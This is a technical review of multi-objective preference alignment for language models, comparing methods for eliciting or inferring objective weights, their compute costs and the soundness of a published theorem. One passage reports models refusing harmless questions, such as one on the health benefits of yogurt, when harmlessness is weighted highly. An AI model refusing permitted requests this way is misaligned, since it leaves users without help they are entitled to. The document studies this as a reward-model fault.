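Pan and colleagues tried to learn weights for language-model answers from at most four comparisons per person. They replayed choices that 80 MultiPref evaluators had already made, using each person's earliest pairs on which the objectives conflicted. They kept all the weights consistent with these choices and predicted a winner for a later pair only if every remaining set of weights favoured the same answer.

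For 78 of the 80 evaluators, at least one set of weights fitted the choices. This is weak evidence that the weights were useful, and for 14 of the 78, the recorded choices did not rule out any set of weights. The method decided 110 of 4,847 later pairs that the rule without weights had left undecided. The evaluator had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the method predicted it wrongly in 16 (15.1%). The rule without weights was wrong in 0.7% of the pairs it decided where the evaluator had a clear preference, but those pairs were easier because the objectives did not conflict.

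An accuracy of about 85% on conflicting pairs is encouraging for so few questions, but the method made predictions for so few extra pairs that most users would hardly notice it. Allowing up to eight questions did not help. The number of evaluators whose choices fitted no set of weights rose from two to four, and the number of extra predictions fell to 98.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues tested comparisons with people more directly in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). They used many people's choices to learn a small set of base reward functions, then represented a new user's reward as a weighted sum of them. The base functions need not correspond to familiar qualities such as helpfulness, so a user could not sensibly state the weights. However, about ten responses from the user are enough to estimate them.

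In a test with real users, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. This is better evidence for chatbots than the heart-transplant study, because people judged answers from a language model. But the test did not compare the learned weights with weights that users chose themselves. Users also have to answer the initial questions, and they cannot easily inspect or correct the learned weights if the base functions have no clear meaning.

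### Correcting a description in words

A program can also show people what it has inferred from their choices and let them correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with moral dilemmas and films. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then groups the reasons into named dimensions, which for films include humour, emotional depth and the intensity of the action. The researchers then find a direction for each dimension in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text describing an option.

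Participants made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, two groups saw three guesses about their tastes. One group could keep or remove each guess, and the other could change its strength on a five-step scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip something to loving it. A third group saw no guesses.

The algorithm combines choices and corrections by looking for the weights θ that minimise

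−Σ log σ(uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ describes how the chosen option in round t differed from the rejected one on each dimension. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the choices. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards θ̄, the average of what the person accepted or corrected. A larger μ makes the corrections count for more. Unlike objective weights, these weights can be negative, since a person may dislike violent or sentimental films.

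The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In all, 450 people completed the study on dilemmas and 449 the study on films. The table shows how much each addition improved predictions of held-out choices.

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, without corrections | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove guesses | +4.5 | −0.7 |
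| Adding the option to change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from using sensible dimensions, which required no extra work from participants. Corrections helped in three of the four comparisons, and they helped most when the algorithm had data on only a few choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned settings such as μ after the experiment, using some participants to choose the settings and others to measure the gain, so a new application would need its own trial run.

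Participants also preferred the summaries that reflected their corrections, even in the film group, where removing guesses had not improved the predictions. A chatbot developer who asked users only whether they felt well understood could therefore overestimate how much had been learned about them.

Checking written statements is easier to understand than choosing percentages, but it still takes time. Users had to review three guesses after each of 20 choices, or 60 statements in total. The median session, including instructions and final ratings, lasted about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films.

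Wojtowicz and colleagues also found dimensions for language-model answers, such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but did not ask people to use them. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers in the embedding, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions in each of the two domains the study tested on people. The gains may therefore not carry over to chatbot answers, although some of the missing variation may not matter to users.

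### Ranges and limits

A person who can't say whether safety deserves 30% or 35% of the weight may still be sure that it deserves at least 20%. Pan and colleagues examined how much can be concluded from such a rough statement. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models, naming an overall winner as well as judging them on four objectives: task performance, communication style, quality of interaction, and trust and safety.

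The researchers allowed each weight to be anywhere from 20% to 40% and declared a model the winner only if it won under every permitted set of weights. If a model is better on three objectives and worse on the fourth, its least favourable weights are 20% on each of the three and 40% on the fourth, and it still wins by 60 to 40. If it is better on two objectives, equal on one and worse on one, its least favourable weights produce a tie, so the comparison stays undecided.

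Of 30,425 comparisons, 78.0% needed no weights, because one model dominated the other. The ranges settled another 2.5%. The declared winner contradicted the person's clear overall choice in 3.9% of the cases settled by ranges, compared with 0.9% of the cases that needed no weights.

A second set of ranges let the weight on safety rise to 55% and each of the others fall to 10%. A model no longer won automatically by being better on everything except safety, because the other three objectives could have as little as 45% of the total weight. This set settled 79.7% of all comparisons, slightly fewer than the first set's 80.5%.

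These results suggest that exact weights often make no difference, at least when people judge the objectives themselves. The share may be inflated, since people who like one model overall may also rate it higher on each objective. Pan and colleagues chose the ranges, so their experiment does not show whether users can state suitable ones. Like a single weight, a range also depends on the units of the scores, so "between 20% and 40%" means something different if the safety scores double.

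A limit requires another kind of judgement. Instead of saying how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm, someone decides how much harm is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then looks for the model with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit. Training combines the reward r and the cost c in the form

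(r − λc) / (1 + λ).

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. It acts as an adjustable weight that gives avoiding harm a share of λ/(1 + λ), which is one third at λ = 0.5 and two thirds at λ = 2. Nobody has to choose this share. Doubling all the costs and the limit would not change which models are acceptable.

The limit needs a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained only on comparisons lacks. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked annotators whether each answer was safe, and trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative costs.

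"Safe RLHF" trained the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds with a limit on average cost, where cost is a score for how harmful an answer is. Both people and GPT-4 judged the model's answers. The test showed what a developer can do with a limit, but it didn't examine whether ordinary users can choose one. Developers still have to define "unsafe" and decide how much average cost to allow. An average can also hide serious failures. With a limit of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 would offset one answer with a cost of 9.

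The limit applies to the whole trained model, so users cannot change it for a single request. A landlord who wants more caution than the limit requires would need another way to ask for it.

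## How much compute do unneeded weight combinations cost?

Unneeded weight combinations can waste compute in two ways. Training a separate model for each combination takes a full run every time. A single weight-conditioned model needs only one run, but some of the weights sampled during that run may do little to improve it. Several teams have measured the compute used by separate runs. The evidence on unhelpful samples is weaker because it mostly compares finished models and includes little data on the compute needed to reach a given quality.

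### One run per setting

A grid in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. They compared how many hours a two-objective grid and five alternatives took on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11, one per setting | 101.94 |
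| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2, one per objective | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each expert on a lopsided mixture of the rewards instead of a single one.

The eleven MORLHF runs took 9.27 hours each on average. MAESTRO covered every weight from 0 to 1 in 8.95 hours, about as long as one fixed-weight run. At 9.27 hours a run, a full grid would take 612 hours for three objectives and 9,277 hours for five, which is more than a year on one A100. The actual times would be somewhat higher, because each extra objective adds a reward model that must score every answer.

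The compute saved depends on how many weight settings the single model replaces. With five settings instead of eleven, MORLHF would have taken about 46 hours, and MAESTRO's advantage would have shrunk from elevenfold to fivefold.

Yang and colleagues used five weight settings when they measured training compute on HH-RLHF. Their MORLHF runs took 1,477.1 GPU hours in total, and the two experts for Rewarded Soups took 622.7. Rewards-in-Context took 54.0 GPU hours without its online stage and 153.2 with two online rounds, so the full method used about half as much compute as one MORLHF run. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it used more than twice as much as one run.

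Dataset size may explain part of this difference. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training prompts and BeaverTails has 30,000, so a reinforcement-learning run that goes through every prompt once is much shorter on BeaverTails. The offline stage of Rewards-in-Context took 20,000 steps on both. The ranking of the methods that use less compute therefore depends on the setup, but training a grid of MORLHF models used by far the most compute in both comparisons.

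Using less compute per run helps, but the total still grows with the number of weight settings. MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues designed to avoid reinforcement learning, took 4.0 GPU hours per model on safety questions, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. On long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, it took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. Eleven MODPO models for the safety task would still take 44 GPU hours. If training a weight-conditioned model takes about as much compute as one MORLHF run, as it did for MAESTRO, it requires less than MODPO once users need four settings.

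### Who pays for the grid

The number of these runs that are unneeded depends on what people want from the models. A company that has settled on one balance needs one run, while a company that serves users with eleven different priorities may need all eleven.

Researchers have mostly responded to the compute demands of the grid by skipping runs. When Yang and colleagues moved from two objectives to three, they trained MORLHF only at equal weights. Liu and colleagues left MORLHF out of their plots of Pareto fronts, citing the compute it requires. Many comparisons therefore lack models trained directly for each setting, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

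The complaint about wasted combinations does not apply to Liu and colleagues' experiment on general chat. Neither the equal-weight baseline nor the version with the adapter tried a range of combinations for the same prompt, so the adapter had none to eliminate. Training the adapter took a small amount of extra compute, so any benefit in this experiment has to come from better answers.

### What a single run can waste

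In Lee and colleagues' test, replacing the grid with a single model saved 93 GPU hours. Training that model took nine, so choosing better weights during its run could save at most nine more, and only if nearly every weight combination drawn was useless. Both figures would be much higher for a larger language model, but better weights still couldn't save more compute than the single run uses.

The same test is evidence against the idea that training on weights far from the right ones is useless. A MORLHF run uses all 30,000 BeaverTails prompts on one setting. A run that draws weights evenly across the weight simplex uses only about 3,000 prompts on each tenth of it. If training at one setting did not help at others, a single model with the same budget should do much worse than MORLHF. But Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's Pareto front matched or exceeded MORLHF's. They base this on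 plots of the fronts, because their tables of numerical scores don't include MORLHF.

What MAESTRO learned also carried over to other objectives. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the text that states the weights, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. The trained models covered four to five times the range of trade-offs that the original model covered with the same instructions. Apparently the model partly learns how to act on stated percentages, and training can teach this even with weights that nobody would choose for the prompt at hand.

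Gupta and colleagues provide further evidence that random draws can be a reasonable use of compute. They gave the methods similar budgets, training MO-ODPO for two epochs and each of the two experts for Rewarded Soups for one. MO-ODPO drew its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, independently of the prompt, and still produced a better front than Rewarded Soups.

Lee and colleagues could not repeat this success with MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B. After four epochs, the model's answers hardly changed with the weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that the starting model rarely wrote pairs in which each answer was better on a different objective. Without such a difference, the same answer wins at every weight, as on the sunburn prompt. The extra epochs wasted compute, but choosing more suitable weights would not have prevented the waste.

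### Adapter-chosen draws against random ones

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether random draws waste training. The online stage of their weight-conditioned model uses the adapter's weights, while Rewards-in-Context draws its targets at random. The table gives average reward scores when the user asks for equal weights.

| Task | Objective | Rewards-in-Context, offline only | Rewards-in-Context, random draws | Preference Orchestrator |
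|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, two objectives | Summary quality | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| | Faithfulness | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Summaries, three objectives | Summary quality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| | Faithfulness | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| | Second quality score | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Assistant, two objectives | Harmlessness | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| | Helpfulness | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
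| Assistant, three objectives | Harmlessness | −0.51 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| | Helpfulness | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| | Humour | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1.03 |

Preference Orchestrator beat random draws on every score but one of the ten, helpfulness with three objectives, where it scored 1.28 against 1.31. Adding random draws to the offline version of Rewards-in-Context raised seven scores, left two unchanged and lowered one.

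The comparison does not isolate the effect of the draws, because the two systems also use different prompts. Rewards-in-Context prompts contain target scores, while Preference Orchestrator prompts contain weights in both stages. Some of Preference Orchestrator's advantage may come from this difference. An offline-only version of Preference Orchestrator would have helped to separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

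The scores also come from the reward models used in training. Lee and colleagues checked how much this can matter by rescoring existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context fell far behind those of the methods based on reinforcement learning. Preference Orchestrator trains its weight-conditioned model much as Rewards-in-Context does, so its lead needs the same check.

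Liu and colleagues claim that drawing better weight combinations makes training more efficient, but they don't report GPU hours. Their model trained for half as many offline steps as Yang and colleagues' original and sampled a quarter as many prompts in each online round. They say they followed the earlier implementation, but they don't say how long they trained the baseline. If the baseline kept the original settings, Preference Orchestrator reached its scores with considerably less training.

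Their two-objective and three-objective tables probably report the same MORLHF model for each task. In both tables, MORLHF scores 0.78 for quality and −0.66 for faithfulness on summaries, and 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.76 for helpfulness on the assistant task. A model trained with half its weight on each of two objectives should not match one trained with a third on each of three so exactly. MORLHF also has the lowest score of any method on the third objective in both tasks, as one would expect if it had trained on only the other two. The repetition does not affect the comparison with random draws, but it makes MORLHF an unreliable baseline in these tables.

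### Reward curves on different scales

Liu and colleagues also plot the reward during training on general chat. It rises much faster for Preference Orchestrator than for the comparison run, and they take this as evidence of efficiency. They introduce the plot as a comparison with MORLHF, but then say the slower curve comes from PPO with a single reward model.

The two runs therefore measure progress with different reward models. The single reward model was trained on overall preferences, and the four used with the adapter were trained on separate judgements of each objective. Because reward models can differ in scale, a steeper curve does not necessarily mean faster improvement.

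If the plot shows the weighted total, the adapter can also raise the reward without improving the answers. On the locked-door prompt, an answer with full instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, for a total of 0.55 at equal weights. With the adapter's target weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the same answer scores 0.90. To show that the adapter speeds up learning, the researchers would need to score both runs' answers with the same reward model and plot the scores against GPU hours.

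### Draws that suit one pair of objectives and fail on another

Lee and colleagues tested more directly how much the draws of weights matter. They trained the same system on HH-RLHF with three fixed Dirichlet distributions, which differ in how often they produce a lopsided weight. They compared the results with those from MAESTRO's adversary, which shifts the draws towards weights at which the model scores badly.

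| Dirichlet parameters | Draws that give either objective less than 20% |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), edges | 59% |
| (1, 1), even | 40% |
| (5, 5), centre | 4% |

The draws near the centre worked best of the three distributions for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, and its lead was modest on the first pair and much larger on the second.

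This supports part of the complaint. Two runs can use the same amount of training and produce very different models because one run's weights were drawn from a poor distribution. But none of these distributions depends on the prompt, and neither does MAESTRO's. The gains came from finding a better mix of weights for the whole dataset, while Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy.

A developer who wants to use a fixed distribution has to search for a good one, and the search takes compute. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with a parameter of 1.0 on assistant conversations and 0.7 on summaries. When Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO, they tried three values of this parameter, along with three learning rates and two strengths of the drift penalty. At about nine hours a run, trying the three values alone would take 27 hours, three times as long as training MAESTRO once.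 MAESTRO also has settings that someone must choose, such as the adversary's step size, so its 8.95 hours may not include all the work either.

### How MAESTRO treats the worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues also report the lowest weighted score among the eleven settings they tested. The figures are averages over five repetitions of the experiment.

| Lowest weighted score | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
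|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |

On both pairs of objectives from BeaverTails, MAESTRO served its worst-off users much better than any other method. Its hypervolume was 10.59 on the first pair, compared with 9.48 for Bone Soups, and 8.87 on the second, compared with 6.98.

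MAESTRO came fourth of five on summaries by the measure it was designed to improve. Its lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume was only 1.478 to 1.470, and its results varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.111. Its weighted score, averaged over the eleven settings, came third.

Lee and colleagues explain that the two objectives for summaries barely conflict. They took answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness gave the same order for only 26% of pairs, so improving one objective usually meant making the other worse. For the summary objectives, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore learn to write summaries that score well on both, whatever the weights.

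When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with another one, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weight, and separate MORLHF runs produced only slightly different models. A developer who trained the whole grid would waste compute by training almost the same model eleven times. The developer could avoid this with little compute by training at the two end weights first and comparing the results before training anything in between.

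### Wrong weights or wrong scores

Some training runs that seem to use the wrong weights may have a different problem. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when users gave harmlessness a high weight.

The reward model for harmlessness gave these refusals high scores, while a reward model kept out of training gave them low ones. With accurate scores, a useful answer about yogurt would count as harmless too, and a high weight on harmlessness would do no damage. An adapter that put most of the weight on helpfulness would probably stop the refusals, but it would only hide the fault on the prompts it recognised, and training would still have used compute to teach the model to refuse. Better reward models could prevent this at every weight.

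### Training only where the best answer changes

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the broader field MORLHF comes from, has an older method, optimistic linear support, for avoiding redundant runs. The method relies on how the best achievable score changes with the weights.

A model with average scores J₁ and J₂ has a weighted score of wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂, which is a straight line in w. The best achievable score, V(w), is the height of the highest line at each w. With a finite number of models to choose from, V is made of straight pieces. V is also convex, meaning a straight line between two points on V never runs below V.

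In the locked-door example, the lines are 0.2 + 0.7w for the instructions (C) and 0.9 − 0.5w for the locksmith answer (D). On a grid with steps of 0.1, six runs would lead to D and five to C, so nine of the eleven would repeat an earlier result. Optimistic linear support works as follows.

1. Train at w = 0 and w = 1. This finds D and C, which each score 0.9 at their own end.
2. Work out where the two lines cross. They cross at 7/12, where both answers score 0.61. A crossing of this kind is called a corner weight.
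3. Work out how much an undiscovered answer could improve on this. V is 0.9 at both ends and convex, so it cannot be higher than 0.9 at 7/12. The possible gain is at most 0.29.
4. Train at the corner weight with the largest possible gain. If the result still scores 0.61, stop.

The method can stop there because convexity also limits V at the weights it skipped. Between 0 and 7/12, V cannot rise above the straight line joining its values at those two points, and D already reaches that line. The same is true of C above 7/12. Three runs are therefore enough to find the best answer at every weight.

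Suppose another answer, F, scores 0.7 on both objectives. The run at 7/12 would find it, because 0.7 is more than 0.61. F's line crosses D's at 0.4 and C's at about 0.71, so the method would train at those two weights next. If it found nothing better, it would stop after five runs. With two objectives and k answers that are best at some weight, the method needs 2k − 1 runs.

Optimistic linear support compares the score with the highest score still possible, and moves on to other weights once a run has closed the gap between the two. MAESTRO's adversary would instead keep drawing weights near 7/12.

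### Why language models need more than the corners

The guarantee is harder to use with language models because it assumes that every run finds the best model for its weights, and reinforcement learning may not find it. If the run at 7/12 failed to find F, the method would stop too early. Even three perfect runs would take about 28 hours if each took as long as Lee and colleagues' MORLHF runs, less than the grid but more than MAESTRO.

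The drift penalty also smooths the corners. If the reference model gives C and D equal probability and β is 0.1, the best model shifts gradually from one answer to the other as the weights change.

| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that give the instructions | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% | 99% |

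Runs at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 now produce clearly different models, so they are no longer redundant. V stays convex, so a developer can still calculate the largest possible gain between two runs and stop once that gain is small enough.

Lee and colleagues cite *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) to show that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front. In the table, for example, eight of the eleven evenly spaced settings produce a model that gives the same answer at least 90% of the time. To get models that give the instructions 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, a developer would need weights of about 0.49, 0.58 and 0.67.

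Like the crossing point, the range of useful weights depends on the units of the scores. This may partly explain why drawing weights near the centre suited one of Lee and colleagues' pairs and not the other. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness are of the same kind, so their scores may have similar scales. The humour score comes from a classifier for humorous text, and its useful weights could lie well away from the centre.

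### A test at equal budgets

To test whether matching weights to prompts saves compute, researchers would need to train the same weight-conditioned model in four ways that differ only in how the weights are drawn.

| Draws | Overall mix of weights | Matched to the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Even across the simplex | No |
| Adapter-chosen | The adapter's predictions | Yes |
| Shuffled | The adapter's predictions, dealt out to prompts at random | No |
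| Adversarial | Shifts towards low-scoring weights | No |

The shuffled version matters most for Liu and colleagues' claim. It uses the same weights as the adapter-chosen version but assigns them to different prompts, so the weights for the bomb prompt might go to the sunburn prompt. If the adapter-chosen version does better, matching weights to prompts helps. If the two do equally well and both beat uniform draws, the adapter has only found a better overall mix of weights, and a well-chosen Dirichlet distribution might work as well without using the prompts.

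Each version should get the same number of GPU hours, including the time spent training the adapter and generating the extra answers the adversary needs. Recording the scores throughout training would show how soon each version reaches a given quality, which is needed to test a claim about wasted compute.

The choice of test weights could decide the result, because testing only at the adapter's predictions would favour the adapter and testing only at the worst-served weights would favour the adversary. The researchers would need to report results for both sets of weights and across the whole simplex, and score the answers with reward models not used in training.

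If each run took as much compute as one of Lee and colleagues', running four versions five times each would take about 180 GPU hours, less than two of their eleven-run grids.

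## Does a prompt determine the right weights?

Inferring weights from prompts can work only if a prompt contains enough information to determine the balance between objectives, and if the answers people chose in the past reveal that balance. Liu and colleagues assume that people prefer an answer because it balances the objectives well, and that its scores therefore show how much each objective mattered.

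### High scores and important objectives

An answer can score high on an objective that had nothing to do with why people chose it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the two answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". Both are harmless, and people choose Canberra because it is correct. But if Canberra's harmlessness score is higher than its helpfulness score, the adapter learns to give harmlessness the most weight for this prompt.

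The table shows the results for this prompt and another invented one when the targets come from a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, as in Preference Orchestrator. In the carpet example, people prefer cleaning instructions that involve a mild chemical over advice to call a cleaner.

| Prompt (invented) | Preferred answer: helpful, harmless | Rejected answer: helpful, harmless | Target weights | Lead of preferred answer at target weights | Lead at equal weights |
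|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.6, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.95 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Wine stain on a carpet | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.12, 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

On the first prompt, the target weights give the correct answer only a slightly higher reward than the other answer. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the probability of "Canberra" in the exact solution is 54% with the target weights and 92% with equal weights. On the second prompt, the target weights rank the answer people rejected first, so training would push the model towards it.

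A recorded choice usually narrows the weights only to a range. For someone who prefers the instructions for the locked door, that range is anything above 0.58. The choice between Canberra and Sydney is compatible with any positive weight on helpfulness. A softmax of the preferred answer's scores gives a single point instead, which may lie outside the range.

Liu and colleagues could check how often this happens by counting how often the target weights rank the preferred answer first. The count would require no training, because their dataset also contains the rejected answers, but they do not report it.

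### Targets that depend on an arbitrary zero

Suppose three reward models score a preferred answer 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the first objective gets more than 99.99% of the weight. Adding 0.3 to all of one model's scores would not change how it ranks answers, but it would multiply that objective's odds against each of the others by e³, or about 20. An even split between two objectives would become 95 to 5.

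The offset could also differ from one prompt to the next, because reward models trained on comparisons, as Liu and colleagues' were for general chat, have no common zero across prompts. Two reward models could rank the responses in every recorded comparison the same way and still lead to opposite target weights. The comparisons therefore do not determine the targets, which depend partly on where training happened to put the zero for each prompt.

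Developers can reduce the problem by standardizing the scores: subtracting each reward model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as normalized, but the normalization they explain is the softmax. For summaries and assistant conversations, they follow the implementation of Rewards-in-Context and may have adopted some of its scaling. They mention no standardization for general chat.

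Standardizing the scores would remove an offset that is the same for every prompt, but not one that varies between prompts. The targets would also still be extreme. At a temperature of 0.1, an objective that scores one standard deviation above another gets about 22,000 times the other's weight. If two standardized scores were independent and normally distributed, about three-quarters of the targets would put over 99% of the weight on one objective.

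The way a dataset picks its preferred answers can also undermine the premise. Liu and colleagues use UltraFeedback, which has an overall score for each answer and separate ratings on their four objectives. Wang and colleagues explain in their ArmoRM paper that developers turn these into preference pairs by comparing either the overall scores or the averages of the four ratings. If they compare averages, equal weights explain every choice on every prompt, so an adapter has no prompt-specific balance to learn. Liu and colleagues do not say which rule produced their adapter's training pairs.

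### What Theorem 5.1 proves

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that inferred weights beat fixed ones. They assume that each prompt x has right weights w*(x), and define a model's alignment gap as how far it falls short of the best possible model at those weights. Theorem 5.1 gives two bounds. With K for a collection of constants, they are

gap with fixed weights ≥ K · E[‖w*(x) − w_fixed‖²]

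gap with the adapter ≥ K · C² · O(log(1/δ)/N).

N is the number of examples the adapter learned from, C is another constant, and the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The second bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the first does not change. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapter's gap approaches zero with enough data.

The two bounds do not show that the adapter's gap shrinks, because both are lower bounds. If one runner needs at least ten minutes for a course and another needs at least two, the second may still be slower. Showing that the gap shrinks would require an upper bound.

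An upper bound is not hard to find. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B, and training finds the best model for whatever weights it uses. Replacing the right weights w* by other weights w changes any answer's total by at most

ε = B · (|w*₁ − w₁| + … + |w*ₙ − wₙ|).

The score of the best model for w* therefore drops by at most ε when w replaces w*. The best model for w scores at least as high under w, and its score drops by at most another ε when the weights change back to w*. So under w*, it scores at most 2ε below the best model for w*. If the adapter's weights approach the right ones, this gap goes to zero.

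The proof does not show that the adapter learns the right weights. It uses w* for both the right weights and the softmax targets, so Liu and colleagues assume what they would need to show. If the target for the Australian question puts 97% of the weight on harmlessness, more data of the same kind only moves the adapter's output closer to 97%. The proof also assumes that the prompt alone determines the targets, which is false when two people send the same prompt and prefer different answers.

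The bound for fixed weights is also flawed, because its proof treats any change in the total reward as a change in the model's answers and leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose every possible answer to a prompt scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. Moving weight between the objectives changes every answer's total by the same amount, so the best model stays the same and the true gap is zero. The bound still gives a positive gap whenever the fixed weights differ from w*.

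Weights that vary with the prompt can still do at least as well as fixed ones. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes a stronger claim about systems that blend several expert models: if the best blend differs between prompts, no fixed blend can match a network that chooses one for each prompt. In the paper's example, safe prompts may benefit from a larger share of the helpfulness expert because the answers are already mostly harmless, while risky prompts need more of the harmlessness expert.

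In that argument, the user's preference stays the same and only the mixture of experts used to satisfy it changes. The prompt can therefore help determine how a system should carry out a user's priorities without determining the priorities themselves.

### Results on general chat

Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, with equal weights as the baseline. GPT-4o judges the answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of an OpenAI model, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for GPT-4o's bias toward long answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 10.

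| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.08% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| PPO with a single reward model | 39.79% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| WPO, a variant of DPO | 40.06% | 62.0% | 7.81 |
| ADPO, another variant of DPO | 38.90% | 61.9% | 7.97 |
| MORLHF, equal weights | 44.83% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| MORLHF, adapter's weights | 50.35% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

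The adapter raised the win rate by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 19.3 points on Arena-Hard. These are large differences, but the equal-weight baseline is suspiciously weak. Reinforcement learning with equal weights left the model worse than plain fine-tuning on Arena-Hard and gave it the lowest MT-Bench score of all the methods. That run may have had a problem other than weights that didn't suit particular prompts. For example, one reward model's scores could have varied much more than the others' and dominated the sum.

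Methods that use no objective weights came much closer to the adapter. WPO was 1.5 points behind on Arena-Hard, a gap equivalent to seven or eight of the benchmark's 500 prompts, which could easily be chance. ADPO scored slightly higher than the adapter on MT-Bench. The adapter clearly beat both on AlpacaEval 2.

The adapter may also have helped without tailoring the weights to each prompt. If one of the four reward models usually gave scores a point above the others, the softmax targets would put nearly all the weight on that objective for almost every prompt. The adapter would learn to do the same, and the experiment would compare training on one objective with training on four. Liu and colleagues don't report the adapter's average weights or how much they vary between prompts.

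Extreme weights also make the reward stronger relative to the drift penalty. If four objectives have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.5. Putting all the weight on one objective doubles that, so the same β of 0.1 allows the model to move further from its starting point. Part of the gain could come from this weaker constraint.

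### Two missing controls

Comparing the adapter with a tuned set of fixed weights would show whether the weights need to vary by prompt. Liu and colleagues tried only equal weights for their fixed baseline. A small search could also try putting all the weight on each of the four objectives in turn, and using the average of the weights the adapter produces. If one of these fixed settings also won about 63% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a developer would not need an adapter.

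The other control would shuffle the adapter's weights across prompts, as in the test of compute proposed earlier. The weights would stay as extreme as before, so this control would also account for the stronger reward.

| Weights in training | Vary between prompts? | Match the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | No |
| Best fixed weights from a search | No | No |
| Adapter's weights, shuffled | Yes | No |
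| Adapter's weights | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues report the top and bottom rows. The difference between the two lower rows would measure what the adapter gains from using the prompt, and the difference between the top two would measure how much of the reported gain comes from a poor choice of baseline.

### Self-Guided Alignment against its baselines

Wang and colleagues tested Self-Guided Alignment, which predicts scores instead of weights, on six Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Reward models compared each answer with a reference answer on every objective. The table gives win rates averaged over objectives and models. CPO is another method that takes target scores in the prompt.

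| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.8% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 48.1% | 32.4% | 43.0% |
| CPO | 50.9% | 33.0% | 44.3% |
| MODPO | 55.9% | 42.2% | 54.6% |
| Self-Guided Alignment, fine-tuning version | 52.6% | 38.1% | 55.9% |
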